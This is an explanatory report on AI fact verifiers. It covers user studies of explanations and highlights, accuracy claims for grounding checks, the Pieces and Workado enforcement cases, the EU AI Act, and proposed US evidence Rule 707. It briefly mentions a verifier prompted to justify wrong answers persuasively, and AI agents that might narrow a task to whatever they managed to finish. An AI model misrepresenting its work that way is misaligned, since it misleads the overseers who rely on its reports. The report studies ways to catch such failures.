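Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People with explanations accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, but they offset this by rejecting hardly any correct ones. Approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 3.5 when the reader has the full article, about 4.4 when the reader has the passages, and less than 2 when the reader has the explanations.

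If errors were rare, explanations would look even better when judged by overall accuracy. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and people behave as they did in the experiment. Readers of explanations would be right about 95% of the time, accepting 30 wrong answers and rejecting 18 correct ones. Readers of passages would be right only 84% of the time, accepting 10 wrong answers and rejecting about 150 correct ones. Someone checking doses would still prefer the passages, because accepting a wrong dose can do more harm than rejecting a correct one.

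The explanations in this study were not a fair example of what a verifier can offer. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had told the model to justify the answer, though it sometimes objected to a wrong one. The result shows how easily a one-sided explanation persuades people, and a verifier that argued against wrong answers would presumably have done less harm. In the study by Kamei and colleagues, the explanations came from a detector that was nearly always right, and they did no measurable harm.

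Irons and colleagues also found that the explanations affected people's trust in the AI that had produced the answers. On a seven-point scale, this trust averaged 5.4 among people who saw explanations and 4.1 among those who read the full article. The three groups trusted their supporting material about equally. A verifier that explains its verdicts may therefore make a poor chatbot seem better than it is.

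*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also supports showing people sources. In its experiment, 560 people rated genuine and hallucinated answers from models available in 2024. People who saw web search results beside an answer, or ran a search themselves, rated hallucinated answers lower than people who saw the answer alone. Only those who searched for themselves also rated genuine answers higher. Searching may make people think harder about the results, but it takes effort that many would not make outside an experiment.

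*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people use AI advice. Showing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much they followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, although few studies have tested them. For example, a reader who is warned that a verifier often misses wrong dates in tables knows to check those dates, but readers soon stop noticing a general warning that appears under every answer.

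Blanchard and colleagues also point out that most of these studies measured only whether people relied on an answer. A person can doubt an answer and still use it, or check it and miss the error. A label that reduces reliance on wrong answers may have led people to check more carefully, or may just have made them distrust everything. How often people accept correct answers helps to show which happened. The passages in the study by Irons and colleagues made people reject more wrong answers but also more correct ones, so they are not a clear success.

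### Automated fact-checks of the news

News headlines are a harder test because readers often have political reasons to believe or reject them. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) found that fact-checks by ChatGPT did not reliably help people tell true headlines from false ones. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) points out that ChatGPT had labelled only 15% of the true headlines as true.

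Their own study, from July 2026, used a much better fact-checker. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1, searched the web, and began each discussion with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable. The researchers gave it a left-leaning or right-leaning outlook and matching news sources. Depending on the version and the experiment, it correctly labelled 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones.

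| Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust in true headlines (first and second experiment) | Change in trust in false headlines (first and second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96, −1.02 | +0.45, +0.27 |
| Unverifiable | −0.63, +0.19 | −0.49, −0.66 |

Correct verdicts from the chatbot raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, and the chatbot's political leaning made little difference. But when the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust changed about as much as it did after a correct verdict. This drop in trust in accurate information after a mistaken warning is called the tainted truth effect. People were less swayed when the chatbot called a false headline true.

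Based on the first experiment's figures, excluding unverifiable verdicts, a chatbot has to be right on about 51% of true headlines before it raises average trust in them, and on about 37% of false headlines before it lowers trust in those. GPT-5.1 was well above both thresholds, but the early ChatGPT was far below the first.

These thresholds are rough because the researchers did not choose at random which headlines the chatbot got wrong. It probably made its mistakes on confusing headlines, where people might be easier to sway. Participants also had to talk to the chatbot before rating a headline again, and may have felt expected to change their minds. On a social network, people can scroll past a fact-check, and they see many posts that nobody has checked. He and colleagues cite earlier evidence of an implied truth effect, in which readers take false posts to be true because they have no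 warning label. This error of omission can grow worse as labels become more common.

Users of the social network X can ask xAI's chatbot Grok about a post by tagging Grok in a public reply. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied a random sample of 169,137 such requests from March to May 2025. About 18% asked whether something was true, and another 37% asked for information. Grok's replies usually reached few people, so a wrong one would mostly mislead the person who had asked. In the sample, 77% of users appeared only once, though some of them will have made other requests that the sample missed.

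According to Bobek and colleagues, another study found that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only about 54% of the time, though Grok has changed since then. The data also show only what people asked, not whether they believed the replies. Finding out whether Grok's answers change anyone's mind would require experiments like the one by He and colleagues.

### When a mark helps

A mark can help even if the verifier makes mistakes, provided that it improves on what the reader would have done alone. Let c be the share of unsupported claims that the verifier flags. If the reader recognises a share f of the flagged ones as wrong, and a share u of the unflagged ones, then

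share of unsupported claims caught = c × f + (1 − c) × u.

In the study by Irons and colleagues, people with the full article and no other help caught about 74% of the wrong answers. Suppose a reader checks only what a verifier flags and recognises 90% of the flagged errors. With Astra, which flagged 86% of unsupported claims in the test by Do Rosario and Atef, the reader would catch 0.86 × 0.9, or 77%, of the errors. With the decision model jev, which flagged 77%, the reader would catch 69% and would have done better without it. With the version of Vectara's model that caught 10.8% of the hallucinated summaries in RAGTruth, the reader would catch about 10%.

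Besides its small advantage, Astra saves the reader a lot of time. If 95% of the claims are supported, Astra flags about 30% of all claims, and a reader who checks only those catches about as many errors. Jev can also be worth using if the reader doesn't ignore the claims it leaves unflagged. A reader who still catches 30% of the errors that Jev misses catches 76% of all errors. Highlights are therefore most dangerous to readers who check nothing else, and they help most when people still read the whole text.

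Agreement between tools can be falsely reassuring too. Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, watched 22 people check statistical claims in an article with an automatic checker, a chatbot, a table of the data and a tool for drawing charts. People trusted the AI more when several tools agreed and less when its outputs were inconsistent. That is sensible when the AI agrees with a chart the reader drew from the data, but much less so when two language models agree. When jev and Astra checked the same claims, jev's approval added almost nothing to Astra's.

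None of these studies compares ticks on approved claims with highlights on doubtful ones, a choice many developers face. A tick and a missing highlight carry the same information, but a tick may be more likely to suggest that the reader can move on without checking. This is a guess based on how the interviewee understood high confidence, and developers would need to test it.

The participants' task matters more here than the sample size. Twelve people were enough to show that good highlights helped with one kind of quiz, but too few to show how much people differ. Responses from more than 5,000 people gave precise estimates of reactions to a screenshot, but that precision doesn't make the reactions a better guide to what a nurse or a lawyer would do at work. Most participants were also members of the public with no professional responsibility for the result.

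The experiments are probably least informative about long-term use, because errors were common in all of them. In ordinary work, a person might see hundreds of correct ticks before a wrong one, and could easily have stopped checking by then. A company could measure this by adding known errors to a random sample of the documents its staff review, showing the marks on only some of these documents, and correcting the errors before anyone acts on them. After a few months, it would know whether the marks still helped staff find errors.

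## What may be claimed for a verification result, and who answers for it?

A badge that reads "Verified, 95%" leaves readers to guess what a program checked and what the 95% measures. An accurate statement would identify the claim, the source and its date, the verdict, and the verifier and its version. It would also give the verifier's false-verification rate on similar material and list what nobody checked.

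Suppose an insurer's chatbot tells a customer that her policy covers burst pipes up to $10,000, with that badge beside the answer. The insurer could replace the badge with the following statement, in which the figures are invented:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Your policy covers damage from burst pipes up to $10,000." |
| Source | Home policy wording, section 4, dated 1 March 2026 |
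| Verdict | Supported by this source |
| Verifier | ExampleCheck 2.3, run once on 2 December 2026 |
| Error rates | It passed 28 of 400 unsupported claims from our own policy answers (7%). Our staff checked 300 random answers that it approved in November, and 3 were unsupported (1%). |
| Not checked | Exclusions in other sections, later changes to the policy, and whether the customer has paid the premium |

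Of the statement's two error rates, the 7% describes the verifier and should hold as long as the claims stay similar. The 1% is the rate the customer wants to know, but it would rise if the chatbot got worse, so the insurer has to keep checking samples of approved answers. The words "run once" also matter, because a pass after several rewrites is weaker evidence.

The last row is the hardest to fill in, since a verifier can't report a condition that nobody asked it to consider. The system that Sun and colleagues built to check AI agents' work partly solves this problem. One component lists the required checks based on the task and basic information about the starting files, without access to the agent's answer or its account of what it did, so the agent can't shrink the task to whatever it managed to finish. The system also keeps the evidence from each check in a form that someone can rerun.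 An insurer could similarly list everything that a coverage answer depends on, and put whatever the verifier had no evidence for under "not checked".

### Would anyone read it?

Most customers won't read six rows of text beside every answer, and the studies of general warnings suggest that those who do will soon stop. But the insurer can show a short version and link it to the full one:

*Matches your policy wording of 1 March 2026. Exclusions not checked. See the passage.*

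This takes little more room than the badge. The full statement is for people with a reason to read it, such as an auditor or a lawyer for a customer whose claim the insurer refused.

A limitation that could reverse the answer has to stay in the short version. If another section excludes homes left empty for a month, a customer who was abroad needs to know that the verifier didn't check that section. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took a similar view of disclosures in general in a policy statement it proposed in July 2026, which DiResta (2026) describes in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. If an AI system has priorities that users would not expect, its maker can avoid deceiving them by disclosing this, but the disclosure must be conspicuous enough to change what users expect. Fine print or a clause in the terms of service would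 not be enough.

### How products word their results

The large cloud providers sell checks whose scores look alike but mean different things. In 2025, Google Cloud's grounding check returned a support score from 0 to 1 that roughly tracked the share of an answer's claims backed by the supplied facts. Microsoft's groundedness detection marked unsupported passages and reported what proportion of the text was unsupported. Amazon's contextual grounding check returned a confidence score and blocked answers that scored below a threshold the customer chose. If an insurer displayed a 0.95 from Google's check as "Verified, 95%", it would suggest that the answer is probably right, when the check may have found one claim in twenty without support. None of these scores is an error rate, so a customer needs a labelled sample to interpret them. The same is true of Vectara's score, although Vectara describes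 it as a probability.

In 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advertised its logic-based checks as delivering "up to 99% verification accuracy". Accuracy on a customer's own policy could be any lower figure and still be consistent with "up to". The research paper on the method reported soundness above 99%, which is a different measure. Soundness concerns wrong approvals, while accuracy also counts good answers that the system fails to approve, so a very sound system could still reject most of the answers it should pass. Both measures depend on how well language models translate the customer's text into logic.

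In 2023 Google gave its chatbot a simpler check, a double-check button that searched the web and highlighted statements in two colours. One colour meant that the search had found similar content. The other meant that it had found either different content or nothing relevant, so users couldn't tell from the colour whether a statement was contradicted or just lacked evidence. Finding similar content is also weaker than finding support, since a page can discuss the same drug but give a different dose.

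Many chatbot answers appeal to evidence without showing any. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 answers from real conversations, each paired with the user's next message. Among answers that contained something checkable to which the user responded, 31.9% invoked research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. (Users may have seen links that the records didn't preserve.) In 28.7% of these exchanges, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. Someone who asks the chatbot "Are you sure?" gets another answer from the system that made the claim, as Steven Schwartz did in *Mata v. Avianca*. A "verified" badge without a link has the same weakness as "experts agree", because readers can't inspect the evidence it implies.

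### Two companies that had to answer for their figures

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas Attorney General's Office (2024) announced in a press release that an investigation had found the company's figures "likely inaccurate". At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces their patients' data in real time.

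Very few tests could support such a low rate. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, a company would need to check about 300,000 items without finding a severe hallucination. If the items were single statements and people checked them at the clinicians' pace in the VeriFact study (2.4 minutes each), this would take about 12,000 hours. The claimed rate also means little without a definition of "severe". According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces also claimed a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001%, which equals 1 in 100,000. A hospital would need to know how a critical hallucination differs from a severe one, and whether Pieces counted them per statement or per summary.

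Pieces denied any wrongdoing, and the settlement is not a court finding that its figures were false. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) summarises the terms. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a measure of its products' output, it must either explain what the measure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also disclose known or reasonably knowable limitations of its products and tell users how to prevent misuse. These terms cover much of what is in the insurer's statement above, but they don't require Pieces to achieve any particular level of accuracy.

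The FTC charged Workado with deception for claiming that its detector of AI-written text was more than 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing text. On non-academic text, its accuracy was about 53%. The benchmark didn't match the users' material, a familiar problem that here became grounds for the charge.

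An FTC official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". Whether that is fair depends on what the 53% measures, and the FTC describes it in two ways. Its formal analysis calls the figure the accuracy on AI-generated text, which would mean that the detector caught 53% of AI-written texts. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts, a flag would multiply the odds that a text was AI-written by 53. If it wrongly flagged 53% of them, a flag would not be evidence of AI writing. The FTC's press release instead calls the figure the accuracy on general-purpose content, which fits the comparison with a coin toss if the test included equal numbers of human and AI texts. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without both error rates, even when it comes from a regulator.

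The FTC's final order prohibits Workado from making claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them, and it must keep that evidence. The proposed terms also required Workado to describe the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. Breaking a final order can cost a company up to $53,088 per violation.

### What changed in 2026

The FTC's proposed policy statement of July 2026 would apply similar reasoning to AI systems in general. As DiResta explains, a wrong output does not by itself break the law, but a company may deceive consumers if it misrepresents how likely wrong outputs are. Most of the proposal addresses the FTC's stated concern that companies may distort their systems' outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims (FTC, 2026). The FTC invited comments until 31 July. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI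 Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth, and urge the FTC to withdraw the proposal and concentrate on protecting consumers. Withdrawing it would probably make little difference to vendors of verifiers, because the Workado order already shows that the FTC will act on an unsupported accuracy claim.

In October, at least eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. The allegations Levy describes concern harm and deception, not a published error rate, so Pieces and Workado remain the closest precedents for a verifier.

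A vendor's responsibility also has limits. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. DiResta reports that the FTC refused to treat a tool as unlawful merely because someone might use it to deceive. By that reasoning, the maker of a citation checker would be responsible for what it claimed about its flags, but it would probably not answer to the FTC if a conference punished an author because of a flag.

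The organisation that uses a verifier has its own responsibilities. The Texas attorney general said that hospitals must consider whether an AI product is appropriate and train their employees accordingly. An insurer that copies a vendor's 95% figure onto its own badge is making the claim to its customers, and would be wise to have evidence for it. Professionals also answer for what they sign. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted fake cases generated by ChatGPT.

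### The EU's rules on accuracy and oversight

The European Union's AI Act imposes some of these duties before anything goes wrong, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include tools that help judges research facts and law, and some that make decisions about jobs or education. A verifier for a shop's chatbot would not normally be classed as high-risk.

Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to state its accuracy, and the measures used, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias. The Act does not set a minimum accuracy or specify which measure to use. A provider could therefore declare only balanced accuracy, which did not show the difference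 between pplx and gpt-6-sol, so buyers would need to ask for both error rates.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Providers should therefore check the amended dates.

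### Machine evidence in US courts

Suppose a paralegal runs a verifier on the other side's technical report and offers the court a printout that lists 12 of the report's 40 citations as not supporting the text. If an expert witness testified to the same finding, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would require the party offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. The paralegal offers no opinion, and it isn't clear that Rule 702 covers the printout.

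Proposed Rule 707 is meant to close this gap. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the latest draft. A party offering AI output without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's conditions if that rule would apply to the same evidence from a witness. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice.

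The draft's explanatory note lists questions for the judge, and several of them apply directly to verifiers:

- Has anyone validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case?
- What records does the system keep, and can someone reproduce or audit the result?
- Have organisations independent of the developer evaluated it, and does the opponent have access to it?
- Has the opponent received enough information about how and why it works?

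A benchmark score would probably not answer the first question for the paralegal's printout, because the usual benchmark consists largely of news, meetings and Wikipedia, not engineering reports. The version and date in an accurate verification statement would help answer the second. The note suggests that, if the court admits the evidence, the judge consider telling the jury not to assume that a result is reliable just because a machine produced it.

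Rule 707 is not in force. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the dates. The committee in charge of the federal rules approved the first version for publication in June 2025, and public comment ran from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. In May 2026 the evidence committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it, and in June the parent committee sent it back for further study. The evidence committee planned to consult technology experts at a mini-conference in the autumn (LexVisio, *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, 2026). The revised version would need a new round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect, or mid-2029 at the earliest.

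### Should a verifier meet the standard for an expert?

One argument for the expert standard is that lawyers can't cross-examine a verifier as they would an expert, whom they can ask why she called a citation unsupported and whether she would say the same about a similar one. Another is that, without a rule like 707, a party might avoid the reliability test simply by not calling an expert. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

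Other commentators saw no problem yet and preferred to wait. According to LexVisio, the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Many objected to the first version's scope. WLF (2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out that any computer printout is literally "machine-generated evidence". The revised draft instead refers to artificial intelligence, defined as a system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which would include a verifier.

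Some critics feared that the rule, by setting out how to use AI evidence without an expert, would make doing so easier. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth's reply seems convincing for the current draft, which normally requires an expert.

A harder objection is that an expert may have little to explain, because nobody can trace in detail why a large language model answered "supported" for one claim and not for another. Under the draft note, a court should usually exclude the result of a process that nobody can explain, but a party can overcome this by having an expert show how the system was trained, together with evidence, such as validation studies, that its error rate is low. Most of the argument about a verifier would therefore be about how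 it was tested. The opponent could ask the expert who chose the claims, how many were unsupported, whether the annotators agreed, and how the verifier's errors varied with the kind of document. Those questions are useful, and a written report can't answer follow-ups. Still, an expert could cost far more than a small dispute is worth.

The procedure would be excessive for most verdicts outside court. A shop that loses only a refund when its verifier is wrong doesn't need a witness. It makes more sense to ask the draft note's questions when someone could lose a job, a publication or medical treatment because of a verdict. That person should be able to see the evidence and learn how often the verifier is wrong on similar cases.

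An organisation can often avoid the question by treating the verdict only as a reason to check the sources. If the paralegal reads the 12 flagged citations and the sources behind them, she can show the court the passages, and the judge can compare them without trusting the verifier. The verifier's error rate still affects which citations she examines and how many bad ones she misses, but a wrong flag only wastes the time she spends checking it.
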